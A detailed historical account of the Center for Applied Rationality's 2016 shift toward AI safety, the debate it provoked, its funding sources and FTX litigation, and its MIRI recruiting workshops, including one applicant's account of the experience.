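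Salamon would not promise to serve every use of rationality evenly. She wrote that CFAR was too small to pursue all opportunities "without horrible dilution". This surprised a reader who thought of rationality as the general principles of finding the truth, and who asked how much the teaching had to vary with its use. If the skills are general, a focus on AI safety changes who gets a place at a workshop but not what is taught. If teachers have to adapt the skills to each subject, the focus will gradually change the lessons too, and participants from other fields will get less out of them.

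Readers of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* also disputed the point about size. The statement compared CFAR to a driver who has decided to go a certain distance before turning round, and who gains nothing by slowing down out of doubt about the direction. A critic replied that a driver can take only one road at a time, whereas CFAR could go in "at least nine" directions at once. Both sides were exaggerating, since a charity with a small staff can run two or three kinds of programme, as CFAR was already doing, but could hardly run nine well.

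The statement described CFAR's students as people "in an unusually good position to help the world". Another reader asked whether there was any evidence that they were better placed than people in rich countries with the same IQ. Friendlier readers mostly found the document hard to follow, although CFAR had just said that it needed to become intelligible. One listed nine examples of jargon from its opening paragraphs, including "original seeing" and "thinker/doer", and warned that it would put off people CFAR wanted to attract. Another thought the document read less like a mission statement than like Salamon's thoughts on CFAR's identity.

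### Whether the methods would bend

The most sustained criticism in the comments on the second post came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 camps. The lawyer argued that CFAR's methods were still developing and that neutrality protected them. If official policy held that AI risk was the most important cause, and the staff worked and socialised with people who agreed, they would be strongly tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that supported this view. Students would then receive the best tools that encourage people to reduce AI risk, which might not be the best tools overall. Even if the teachers were perfectly honest, CFAR would learn only from people who care a lot about AI, and they may think alike in other ways.

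The lawyer added that nobody could tell whether the new approach was working. Anyone can check the average temperature to see whether global warming is slowing, and someone who has spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing a warhead knows that something is wrong. AI risk has no such check. Only technical experts could even try to judge progress, and CFAR proposed to train the best of them, who might come to see CFAR as a source of wisdom. The lawyer wondered how many would "retain the capacity to accuse you of failure".

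A defender complained that the lawyer had listed the drawbacks without weighing them against the benefits, so the lawyer tried to compare them. The lawyer thought seminars for AI researchers were a good idea and was happy for CFAR to spend half its effort on them. Spending all of it might mean running four such seminars a quarter instead of two for researchers and two for the public. The lawyer thought the two extra seminars were worth less than the techniques that people with other interests would have contributed, and that specialising completely would therefore increase the risk from AI.

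The defender answered that a count of seminars left out the main benefit, coordination. If everyone in a group is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, they can make plans that depend on one another's plans. Such plans fail if CFAR keeps presenting itself as more or less neutral, because nobody can be sure of the others' commitment. Dropping neutrality would also show how seriously CFAR took the cause, and might persuade others to take it more seriously. The defender thought the benefit was hard to measure but distrusted anyone who was confident it was small.

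This is a real advantage, but only in a group where everyone is committed. CFAR intended to keep its public workshops, where guests could not assume that the others were committed, so specialised events would have brought most of the benefit without a new mission for the whole organisation. A community of independent thinkers will also accept only so much coordination. When one reader of the first post proposed that rationalists choose a leader many would make sacrifices for, and suggested the investor Peter Thiel, others objected that a single leader makes every mistake more damaging and that people in a hierarchy have fewer new ideas.

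The same defender conceded that AI safety had no obvious feedback loops and said it was "important enough to work on anyway". That is a good reason for a researcher to work on AI, but it does not help a school find out which of its lessons are useful. A school could still test its lessons on subjects where errors show up quickly, such as project deadlines or business forecasts. To do that, it would want students who work on such things, and the new mission gave those students a lower priority.

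The lawyer was also disappointed, having hoped in 2011 for rationalist tycoons, mayors and Olympians. Five years later the lawyer saw some happy families, an annual holiday party, engineers who were perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more productive, and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could judge until it was too late. Others thought this unfair to the Future of Life Institute. Its co-founders Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn had attended CFAR workshops, and its conference in Puerto Rico had helped bring in Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million to AI safety. If CFAR deserves some of the credit for that, the example is a better argument for AI safety than for the change of policy, because Tegmark and Tallinn attended while CFAR still presented itself as neutral.

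### A separate organisation, reputations and donors

Several people suggested dividing the work between two charities. One reader of the first post, who thought AI safety important, wanted a new organisation to work on reasoning about AI while CFAR continued as before, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. The reader warned that outsiders would suspect an AI safety organisation of having a hidden purpose even if its staff taught general rationality sincerely, and that some would stay away. Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there was not enough money or staff for a good standalone rationality organisation. The reader guessed the opposite, and thought there would clearly be enough for both organisations within a few years. The reader added that in that case the neutral charity should keep CFAR's name, because the name was worth more to it than to the AI safety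 charity.

Another reader proposed a thought experiment about how much the division would matter. Two copies of CFAR start with the same team and work separately for two years, one on rationality in general and the other on AI safety. Each then writes a curriculum for the other. If the general copy wrote the better course for AI researchers, specialising would have been a mistake even for the purpose of AI safety. CFAR was betting that the AI safety copy would write the better one.

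The worry about reputation was mutual. Someone who had really enjoyed a workshop that May told Salamon they had come partly because CFAR was, or at least appeared to be, separate from MIRI. They fully supported rationality but were very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI and embarrassed to be associated with it. They most feared that friends would respond, "oh, the basilisk people?", a reference to a much-mocked thought experiment from Less Wrong in which a future AI punishes those who did not help to create it.

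Zolayvar (2016) put the change up for debate on Arbital, an online discussion platform, in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*. Timothy Chu replied that the main danger was to the brand, and that CFAR could limit it. Chu suggested that if the link with AI proved toxic, the same people could start a new programme under another name, and the public might not remember or care who they were. But a new name would protect them only as long as people did not connect the new programme with CFAR, and four days earlier Salamon had promised to avoid methods that work less well once people understand them.

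The decision had an immediate but small effect on donations. The lawyer, who had been giving modest amounts each year, expected to stop. A second donor had already been holding back because CFAR seemed to favour certain causes. This donor now would not give "even 1 cent", but offered to support a neutral institute more generously than CFAR. Another reader of the same post liked the new direction and planned to keep giving. Salamon told someone who was planning to support MIRI that both charities were very good buys that year, and that the case for MIRI would probably be more straightforward. Most of CFAR's money came from people who already cared about AI risk, so a few small donors could not decide its future.

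### A change of aim or an admission

One reader of the first post wondered if CFAR was conceding that it could not help people with anything except AI safety. Another suspected that CFAR had always planned to focus on AI safety once it had "built a base of people who like them". Salamon had promised that a later post would discuss how much of a change the new mission was. She had also written that the staff had been thinking about AI, and "backchaining partly from it", since before newspapers began covering it.

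There is plenty of earlier evidence that AI was part of CFAR's purpose. In October 2013 Yudkowsky said MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and pass "community growth stuff" to CFAR as far as possible, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality general support*, which explains a $1,035,000 grant, mentions that CFAR was particularly interested in bringing more talent into work on AI risk. A reader of the mission statement also asked how CFAR's workshops for machine learning researchers and on AI safety strategy had gone, which implies that CFAR had run them before it announced the new mission.

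Some people already knew about CFAR's wider ambition. One commenter remembered CFAR telling effective altruists at a 2014 conference that it looked for people with some mixture of rationality, altruism and competence, and hoped these qualities would spread to others at the workshops. The commenter first wrote that CFAR explained this every year, but corrected the claim after realizing they clearly remembered only one occasion. On this account, CFAR already planned to produce people who could solve the world's problems, and the 2016 announcement narrowed that plan.

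However, some founders had agreed to something different. In a footnote to the second post, Salamon wrote that she had "goofed this up historically", most notably with Galef and Smith, who joined in 2012 intending to create a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed most such lapses on poor planning rather than "strategic deviousness", and compared them to telling a friend a project will be ready by Tuesday and then not finishing it.

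The comparison is too kind to her. The friend can see on Tuesday that the project is not ready, but a colleague who believes that an organisation is neutral may work there for years before finding out that the person next to them has another goal. Still, the record does not fit a long deception well either. The Singularity Institute published its hopes of recruiting through rationality training in 2011, before CFAR existed, and a group with something to hide is unlikely to have done that.

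In the announcement Salamon was largely admitting to an aim she already had, but it changed the aim of CFAR as an organisation. An organisation's aim includes what its staff and supporters have agreed to work for, and until December 2016 they had not all agreed to this. Salamon herself seems to have felt the difficulty. In the debate on Arbital she said that CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", then added that she had not worked out how to say it clearly and asked for help. The idea is coherent, since a laboratory can pursue pure science because it tends to produce useful inventions. But the people in charge decide when the pure science has gone on long enough, and a guest or employee who cares only about the science has good reason to want to know that.

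For this reason many people welcomed the announcement even when they disliked its content. One reader who did not think AI safety was important disliked CFAR's goals but was happy that it was being explicit about them. According to a commenter on *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, the blogger Ozy similarly thought that, to the extent that CFAR already had this goal, it was better to be honest about it. The commenter guessed that Salamon believed people urgently needed reasoning good enough for AI, and would develop it sooner by working on the details of one subject than by keeping in contact with many kinds of people. The commenter still thought it would be incredibly good to have a truly neutral organisation as well.

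Effective altruists later had much the same argument among themselves. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, decided to concentrate on AI and to set a much higher bar for new material on anything else. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the movement's turn towards AI, considers the defence that such moves are only a step towards honesty, because AI careers had always been the main measure of success. The essay rejects this as begging the question, because it assumes that the movement had never sincerely wanted people to do the most good, all things considered. If it had, then letting them reach their own conclusions was part of the aim. Galef and Smith could have made the same objection in 2016.

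The new mission did not settle what CFAR was for. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a public question session in December 2019, the staff suggested that people might ask whether CFAR should adopt a less general name. They also offered to explain why they did so much recruiting for alignment research but "wouldn't be happy doing only that".

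## Who paid for CFAR and what they wanted from it

In the December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon writes that most of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI. They gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, and to a lesser extent for other AI safety projects, or because they believed it would help with AI risk in some other way. This is her recollection, and she gives no breakdown. The grant records mostly support her account, although the largest funder in them, Open Philanthropy, was interested first in effective altruism.

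### What the guests paid

In an informal overview of its finances, CFAR reports that it received about $1.5 million in the first eleven months of 2019. Grants made up 84 per cent and workshop revenue 16 per cent, or about $240,000, the equivalent of some sixty guests paying the full $3,900. CFAR had spent about $1.4 million by the beginning of November, so workshop revenue covered roughly a sixth of its spending.

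Even the workshop fees were partly a kind of donation. According to Salamon, a significant part of this revenue came from effective altruists who had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. Some may also have thought of CFAR as an effective altruist organisation that deserved support. They were less put off by the price because they counted it as an altruistic expense.

This matters because a school can use fees to judge whether its lessons work. Someone who pays $3,900 for their own benefit and gets nothing out of the course will probably warn their friends. But a student who pays for the sake of the world cannot see the result by the end of the course, or perhaps ever, and may keep recommending it out of loyalty to the cause. In 2012 Salamon had hoped that paying students would keep the teachers answerable to them. By 2019 student fees covered only a small part of CFAR's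 work, and many students had a reason to pay that did not depend on what they learned.

Salamon recalls that, besides possible AI safety researchers, the guests she thought most worth inviting back included likely donors to CFAR or to an effective altruist organisation.

### Open Philanthropy, 2016 to 2020

CFAR had very small reserves when Open Philanthropy first gave it a general grant in 2016, because a fundraiser the previous winter had gone badly. The grant was $1,035,000 over two years. Of that, $120,000 was for EuroSPARC, an eight-day summer programme in Europe for about twenty mathematically gifted teenagers, and the remaining $915,000 was for the workshops and for CFAR itself.

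Open Philanthropy said openly that CFAR's management and operations were below the standard it normally expected, and that it had seen only limited improvement in two years. But it shared CFAR's values and believed that CFAR had already drawn some talented people into the causes effective altruists favour, particularly AI risk. It also hoped the grant would help fix some of the weaknesses. CFAR planned to spend $720,000, about 70 per cent of the grant, on "organizational improvements" such as higher salaries, an executive assistant, an operations employee and outside accountants. It set aside $100,000 for scholarships, enough for about 25 full-price places.

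Open Philanthropy gave three examples of CFAR's success. It understood from CFAR and from comments by Max Tegmark that the workshops played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute. The founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, described CFAR as influential in the company's success. The 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program appeared to have found researchers for MIRI. Open Philanthropy relied largely on self-reports for the first two examples and claimed only that they were plausible.

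When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it found the value of extra researchers at MIRI hard to judge but guessed that they might be quite valuable. It then finished a separate evaluation of MIRI and arrived at a "substantially lower estimate", though it was still quite unsure. A recruit's value depends on the value of the research they are hired to do, so CFAR could have filled every vacancy at MIRI and still have achieved little in its funder's view. Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without the AI or machine learning experience that the field needed.

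The funder listed six groups of questions to ask later. It wanted to know how many alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR, whether the summer programme and similar efforts had led to new hires at MIRI, and whether other groups working on AI risk had found staff or donors through CFAR. The other questions dealt with CFAR's record-keeping, the scholarships and EuroSPARC, and none of the six groups covered whether participants reasoned better after a workshop.

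The second grant, in January 2018, was for $1 million over two years. The money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which lists the grant in its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*. By then CFAR had largely met its targets for becoming better run. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* says the new grant would be judged mainly by whether CFAR could provide adequate evidence that its programmes had helped people with outstanding potential do more good in their careers.

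Two years later Open Philanthropy ended its general support with an "exit grant" of $375,000. It repeated its reasons for being interested in CFAR almost word for word, but neither side has published an explanation for the exit with the grant or the accounts. CFAR may have failed to produce the evidence about careers, or Open Philanthropy's priorities may have changed.

Open Philanthropy described its $375,000 exit grant, which CFAR called "partial", as about one year of operating support. But CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the grant would cover little more than three months. The description makes more sense if it meant one more year of Open Philanthropy's own support, reduced from the usual $500,000 or so. CFAR had enough money for about twelve months, counting the grants it expected, and was looking for new donors to avoid major cuts.

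Between September and November 2020, after deciding to stop funding CFAR, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on the long-term future. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, asked what had most increased the good they expected to do. CFAR was in a "second tier" with OpenAI and Less Wrong. On some measures it did as well as the top group, which included 80,000 Hours and the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and on others it did worse. Organisations associated with the rationalists also tended to get negative answers more often than the rest.

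The survey is better evidence of influence than three anecdotes, and makes it harder to argue that Open Philanthropy left because CFAR had influenced nobody. But Rose invited people to take it who already seemed likely to have valuable careers. It therefore missed almost everyone a workshop had put off, and could not show what the respondents would have done without CFAR.

### Jaan Tallinn and the donors shared with MIRI

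Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, was the next largest source of money. Much of his money reached CFAR through other organisations. In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to the grants programme of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports groups working to reduce existential risk. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on BERI's monthly updates, records grants to CFAR of $100,000 that month and $800,000 in January 2018.

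The second grant was the down payment on a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. In 2018, BERI supplied half of CFAR's income of $2.2 million. CFAR spent $2.6 million that year, about 40 per cent of it on buying and renovating the venue and about 25 per cent on salaries. The venue has cost CFAR considerably more than it has brought in since 2020, when the workshops stopped and few other groups booked it.

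In 2019 BERI used about $2 million of Tallinn's donations to start another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the end of that year CFAR was to receive $150,000 from the new fund and $50,000 from Tallinn directly, according to the fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). The money from BERI, the fund and Tallinn came largely from Tallinn himself, though a reader of CFAR's accounts could mistake the three for separate supporters who had each formed a favourable opinion of CFAR.

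At least two of the people advising him also had ties to CFAR. In that round, six recommenders estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each organisation, and the donors decided how much weight to give each recommender. The system favoured grants that at least one recommender was excited about, although any of them could veto the group's endorsement. The five who agreed to be named included Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR who had also been BERI's executive director, and Oliver Habryka, who ran Less Wrong, which was legally part of CFAR. The announcement does not mention whether either of them stood aside when CFAR came up. It must have been hard to find judges in such a small field who knew CFAR well and had no connection with it, and the fund did publish the five names. Still, the grant is weaker evidence of CFAR's quality than the same sum from an outsider would be.

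Several of these donors also supported MIRI. BERI gave MIRI $100,000 in September 2017 and another $100,000 in December, the month it made its first grant to CFAR. The Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes money pooled by effective altruists, gave $150,000 to CFAR and $50,000 to MIRI in one round (*April 2019*, 2019). That summer it recommended another $150,000 for CFAR, which an anonymous donor paid. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) describes the purpose as helping promising people reason better "and find high-impact work, such as reducing x-risk" (existential risk). Few of the other grant descriptions put better reasoning first.

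MIRI was also a customer. At the end of 2019, CFAR expected MIRI to repay it about $215,000 for the summer fellows programme and for AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that served partly to recruit for MIRI. That was nearly as much as CFAR's workshop revenue for the year.

### Less Wrong, Lightcone and the FTX claim

The totals quoted for CFAR's funding include money it did not spend on workshops. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $300,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund. Only $2.41 million of the Open Philanthropy money came from its three general grants. Most of the rest went to summer camps for teenagers, including $560,000 in 2018 for SPARC, the mathematics and rationality camp.

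CFAR was the fiscal sponsor of SPARC, its European counterpart and Less Wrong, which raised their own money and managed themselves. Under fiscal sponsorship, a project that is not itself a charity operates legally as part of one, so its donors can claim tax deductions and it does not need its own board and accounts. In early 2018, for example, BERI gave CFAR $100,000 for a new version of Less Wrong. The team behind the website later became Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs offices and a conference venue in Berkeley.

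In 2022 Lightcone received money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt that November amid revelations of fraud. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, says the grants totaled about $4 million and mostly went to its offices, Less Wrong and a related forum for alignment research. FTX had also paid a $1 million deposit when Lightcone was buying the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel.

The lawyers winding up FTX wanted about $5 million back. In November 2023 CFAR asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware to throw out a subpoena (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). The estate sued on 13 May 2024. The court docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists CFAR as the first defendant, followed by two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, and classes the case as fraudulent transfer. In such a case the fraud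 is on the giver's side, and creditors can sometimes recover what a bankrupt company gave away shortly before its collapse, even from a charity that took the money in good faith.

Habryka disputed part of the sum. He said Lightcone had never owned the deposit, which was still with the company that handled the sale because nobody was left at FTX to take it back. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* describes court filings in which the estate treated the deposit as an unpaid loan. Habryka also said Lightcone had spent or committed nearly all of the grant money before the collapse. He had offered the estate a settlement of about $700,000, which a reader calculated as 17.5 cents on the dollar, and the estate had refused without a counter-offer.

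Other readers asked why Lightcone had not returned the money and had left letters from the estate unanswered. Habryka replied that Lightcone had no money left to return and was in debt until the autumn of 2023. He said he had asked Open Philanthropy for money to repay FTX's creditors, but it declined. He had ignored some letters because every lawyer he consulted advised him to, which he had come to think was a mistake. One reader was reluctant to favour charities in such cases, since the charity had at least got some good out of the money, while the victims had got nothing.

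In July 2024 CFAR asked the court to dismiss the suit as "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The case later settled, and Lightcone gave back about half of what it had received. CFAR bore the legal risk because Lightcone was part of it, although FTX had not been paying for rationality workshops. Habryka noted that the estate had sent all its letters to CFAR and had not distinguished between the charity and its projects. The estate also sued a company called Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., which had never done anything except open a bank account with $50 in it.

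### What the money rewarded

If donors pay a teaching charity for recruits, it does well when it finds them, regardless of what its classes achieve. Its success at finding recruits can differ greatly from the effect of its classes. Suppose one workshop guest already plans to work on alignment and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so without the workshop, while another has different plans and a 1 per cent chance.

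| Guest | Chance without workshop | Chance with workshop | Expected recruits counted | Expected recruits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already interested | 50% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Other plans | 1% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.15 |

The workshop makes more difference to the second guest, but a charity that reports how many alumni work on alignment will prefer the first, who adds almost four times as much to the total. Open Philanthropy understood this problem, so it asked about changes of plan that CFAR had caused. CFAR had to rely on its alumni's opinions of what they would otherwise have done, and it had an incentive to report good results because it needed the next grant.

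Even a perfect count of changed careers would not measure whether people reasoned better. A class might help a participant think more clearly and decide to stay in medicine. That would be a success by CFAR's own account of its purpose, but a donor paying for alignment researchers would have got nothing for the money.

Salamon was concerned about AI before any of these grants, so the donors did not turn a neutral school into a recruiting agency. If the premise behind the workshops was right, good teaching served the donors too. But only a test of the classes could have shown whether the premise was right, and a test would have taken staff time without bringing in any recruits. Open Philanthropy set out its conditions in more detail than any other funder, but it did not ask for such a test.

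## Workshops as a route to a job at MIRI, 2015 to 2020

MIRI had a more specific use for CFAR than most of CFAR's supporters did, because it had jobs to fill. From 2015 to early 2020, the charities ran two programmes in which participants learned CFAR's techniques and MIRI's staff got to know the participants. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was mainly for mathematicians, and the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) were mainly for programmers. Both were free, unlike CFAR's mainline workshops.

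### The summer fellows

CFAR announced the first MSFP at short notice in 2015, as a three-week course in July that would go ahead only if at least fourteen good participants turned up. CFAR looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge, set no formal requirements, and interviewed applicants. One reader of Less Wrong pointed out that most people would already have summer plans. The organisers replied that they could not have planned such a course a year earlier. They said AI risk had since become respectable, so more mathematicians were interested, and running a course for MIRI now did less harm to CFAR's broad appeal.

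MIRI's research team then had three people. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), published a week into the course, MIRI said it wanted to "loosen our talent bottleneck" by finding more people who could do its kind of research. It thought MSFP and a series of shorter summer workshops were likely to produce a few new hires. The following year's course lasted two weeks, and MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) describes it as, among other things, a workshop for developing "new problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions".

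Competition for places grew quickly. In 2017 the course received 50 applications for 20 places. In 2018, when it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program, MIRI (2018) counted more than 170 applications for 30 places. In that year's announcement, CFAR and MIRI told finalists to expect an interview with a MIRI staff member.

By 2019 the course had four aims, listed in CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*. Fellows would learn how their own thinking worked and misled them, and practise noticing gaps in their reasoning, especially about the future of AI. They would also study the main disagreements among alignment researchers and try to do original research. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reports that 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers spent 14 days at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, where they practised double crux, worked on open problems and wrote blog posts about their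 ideas.

An employer learns more about somebody from two weeks of research alongside them than from an interview. MIRI (2018) wrote in its November 2018 appeal to donors that it generally hired agent foundations researchers from people it had got to know through online forums, visits and events like the summer course. Universities often find doctoral students in a similar way. Fellows who hoped for a job at least knew that they would be doing research in front of researchers, and research was the ability MIRI had most reason to judge.

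### Workshops for programmers

In September 2016, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, CFAR ran most of its usual workshop programme for people in machine learning and added a day of discussion about alignment. AIRCS, a joint project with MIRI, started in February 2018. Salamon has said that its groups were smaller, with about 15 guests instead of 23, and that the share of material about AI risk grew over time.

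MIRI had by then begun new research that required a lot of software, and it wanted to hire engineers quickly. It told potential applicants that they needed to be about as capable as a very good Google programmer, but did not need a doctorate or research experience. It drew many of the workshop guests from functional programming, a style of programming close to mathematics, because it thought people in that field had a suitable way of thinking. After MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in the functional language Haskell, he attended about eight to ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to explain AI risk to such people.

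In September 2018 MIRI described AIRCS as a series of invitation-only workshops "targeted at potential future hires who have strong engineering backgrounds". One guest, Ben Weinstein-Raun, had already joined MIRI's staff. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) lists one full-time hire, four interns and about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year from the first eight workshops. Eight workshops of 15 to 20 people would have had 120 to 160 guests, so about 3 or 4 per cent got a job or an internship at MIRI that year. Several more joined other safety organisations.

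A year later, MIRI (2019) said that it "typically" drew its hires and job trials from the AIRCS workshops, that it had run eight of them that year, and that it expected to run ten in 2020. MIRI paid the direct costs and lent researchers to help teach. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a grant of $2,652,500 to MIRI and listed both the summer fellows programme and the workshops for computer scientists among MIRI's plans. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to pay for CFAR's joint programmes through MIRI about a year before it ended its direct support for CFAR.

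### From a quiz to a refusal

Arthur Milchior, a computer scientist from France who had worked mainly on logic and automata theory, later published a detailed account of applying to MIRI. He applied after seeing a Facebook post in February 2019 by Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher who also handled recruiting. Shlegeris thought every software engineer in effective altruism who could imagine wanting to work at MIRI should apply. Milchior was not an effective altruist and had never worked as a software engineer, but he decided to let MIRI judge whether he would fit.

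Applicants began with an online programming quiz from Triplebyte, a company where Shlegeris had been the first employee. Milchior found the quiz very easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he talked about his background and reasons for applying, and made clear that he had only skimmed MIRI's work and was not convinced that AI was a serious risk. He expected this to end his application. The second call consisted of technical questions and a short programming exercise.

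Before deciding, MIRI asked him to complete a two-day programming task and attend an AIRCS workshop. It paid him more for two hours of the task than a French doctoral student earns in a day. *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021) is an account by another applicant, who passed the quiz "particularly well" in February 2020 but whom Shlegeris declined to interview. Shlegeris suggested ways the applicant could change his mind, and the applicant worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Shlegeris was impressed, but two months later he said that MIRI had stopped hiring because of the pandemic.

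At the workshop, Milchior attended classes of about 70 minutes in small groups that kept changing. Many classes taught CFAR techniques such as the inner simulator and double crux, which guests then tried out on a problem of their own. In one of the talks about AI, Shlegeris estimated when machines might match people by comparing the computing done by all the brains on Earth with what computers could do. He then asked the guests what was wrong with his argument. One guest was doing a doctorate related to AI safety, while others were new to the subject and had come out of curiosity.

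The guests also spent a lot of time Circling, an exercise in which people describe what they are feeling and noticing about one another in the moment. Milchior took part in a small circle on each of the first two days and a long one with everybody on the third. Somebody asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI. A former AIRCS staff member later estimated that Circling made up about a quarter of the content.

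Milchior understood it as a request to be as honest as possible about his feelings, in front of people who were considering him for an internship. The other exercises were awkward for him too. One of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary, and the teacher helping him solve it might also have a say in whether he got one. On the last day he had to fill in a feedback form about the workshop without knowing whether he had the job.

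When he mentioned the difficulty to someone from MIRI, they told him to think of the workshop as a place to meet people, not as a job interview. Half a week after the workshop ended, Shlegeris wrote to him that, after more discussion, MIRI did not want to take his application further for now.

### The recruiter's reply

Shlegeris replied publicly to the account, after letting Milchior read his reply. He agreed that the workshop had been decisive. Before it, his best guess had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away. But Milchior was clever and a good programmer, so Shlegeris thought it worth paying for the trip to find out. Afterward, he thought his guess had been right. He considered this perfectly reasonable. He also agreed that mixing a workshop with a job application was awkward, and said he wished he knew how to do it better. He mainly tried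 to address this by being as open with candidates as he could, and he believed he had warned Milchior.

Milchior accepted that he might have forgotten a warning, but he did not remember hearing that Shlegeris had thought him a poor fit from the start, and he would have liked to know. A candidate who knows that an employer considers them a long shot can enjoy the week without expecting much from it, or decide not to go.

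Some details of Milchior's account are unreliable, though nobody disputed the order of events. Shlegeris thought "as honest as possible" was a bad description of Circling. Milchior wrote that Salamon gave the guests a rule against discussing AI safety with people who had not asked about it, but she replied that she had only been describing her own habit. A speaker corrected Milchior's account of his own talk. Milchior was alarmed by how much he had got wrong, but he left the text as a record of how the workshop had felt and said he was glad he had gone.

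The most damaging parts of his account describe what he kept to himself. The workshop was supposed to help people reason openly about AI, but it gave him good reasons to hide his doubts. He thought Shlegeris's forecasting argument made no sense, since large programs do not start working just because computers are fast enough to run them. He gave a milder answer because the full one would have been hard to put into words and, he thought, probably would not have helped him get the job. He had hoped to find out what a developer at MIRI did each day, but never asked the staff directly. On a trip to the beach he told Shlegeris that the workshop would be easier if he already knew he had been turned down, then quickly added that he was not asking to be told. He later called this dishonest.

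He did express others, and a MIRI staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. Milchior suspected that this was why MIRI turned him down, whereas Shlegeris pointed to Milchior's lack of background. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who have read a lot about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it, so an employer who selects for knowledge of the subject will also tend to select for agreement.

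Milchior may have been unusually troubled by this. One person who replied to him thought most people at such events enjoyed them and managed to ignore the chance of being hired. Salamon said recruiting for MIRI was only part of the purpose of AIRCS, which she hoped would lead people into several kinds of safety work. She added that the staff kept making small changes in response to feedback, and that job applications are perhaps always a bit awkward.

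### Judging people after getting to know them

In a 2025 discussion of CFAR's announcement that it would resume its workshops, the former staff member described the same tension from the staff's side. According to this account, AIRCS was part of a long job interview in which staff and guests judged each other and the guests absorbed some of the culture of MIRI and the rationalists. At the same time, the staff tried to help the guests on the guests' own terms, for instance by working through inner conflicts with them. It could "feel callous" to spend days in deep personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly at a staff meeting that the person was not good enough.

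The staff discussed this at the time, and the former staff member thought they had handled it well overall. The arrangement was very odd by professional standards, but the former staff member knew of nobody who had exploited or mistreated a guest. Most guests had a good experience, whether or not MIRI hired them. Most of the others, and perhaps all of them, felt that the workshop had wasted their time. The former staff member asked to hear of any evidence to the contrary.

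This carries some weight, because the witness volunteered the unflattering parts. But a guest who discussed a private difficulty in a circle and was then rejected could not easily tell whether the disclosure had led to the rejection, and might not have complained to people who could still offer a job later. Even Milchior, who later published a long account of the workshop, wrote that he had needed courage to raise the subject with the recruiter. Ordinary employers avoid this problem by keeping people who hear about an applicant's private life out of the hiring decision. AIRCS could have done this by leaving candidates' circles to staff who took no part in hiring. That would have been inconvenient with so few staff, but Shlegeris told Milchior that there was nothing he could do. In the same discussion Sabien was far more critical of how some of CFAR's staff had treated guests.

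### How much of CFAR was recruiting

In October 2021 a commenter on Less Wrong guessed that CFAR was by then about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI and 40 per cent something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Another reader found the answer useless and, perhaps unintentionally, misleading, because the pandemic had stopped nearly all of CFAR's public work. People wanted to know whether the description had been right while the workshops were running.

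A former insider said that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's effort, programmes and teaching did not serve to bring people to MIRI. The exceptions were that CFAR ran MSFP and a few similar programmes, and that it "kept its eyes out" at its ordinary workshops for promising people who might be interested in MIRI. According to the insider, AIRCS then began as a fairly independent project of some of the staff, with occasional logistical help from CFAR. CFAR gradually put more into AIRCS, until it was one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

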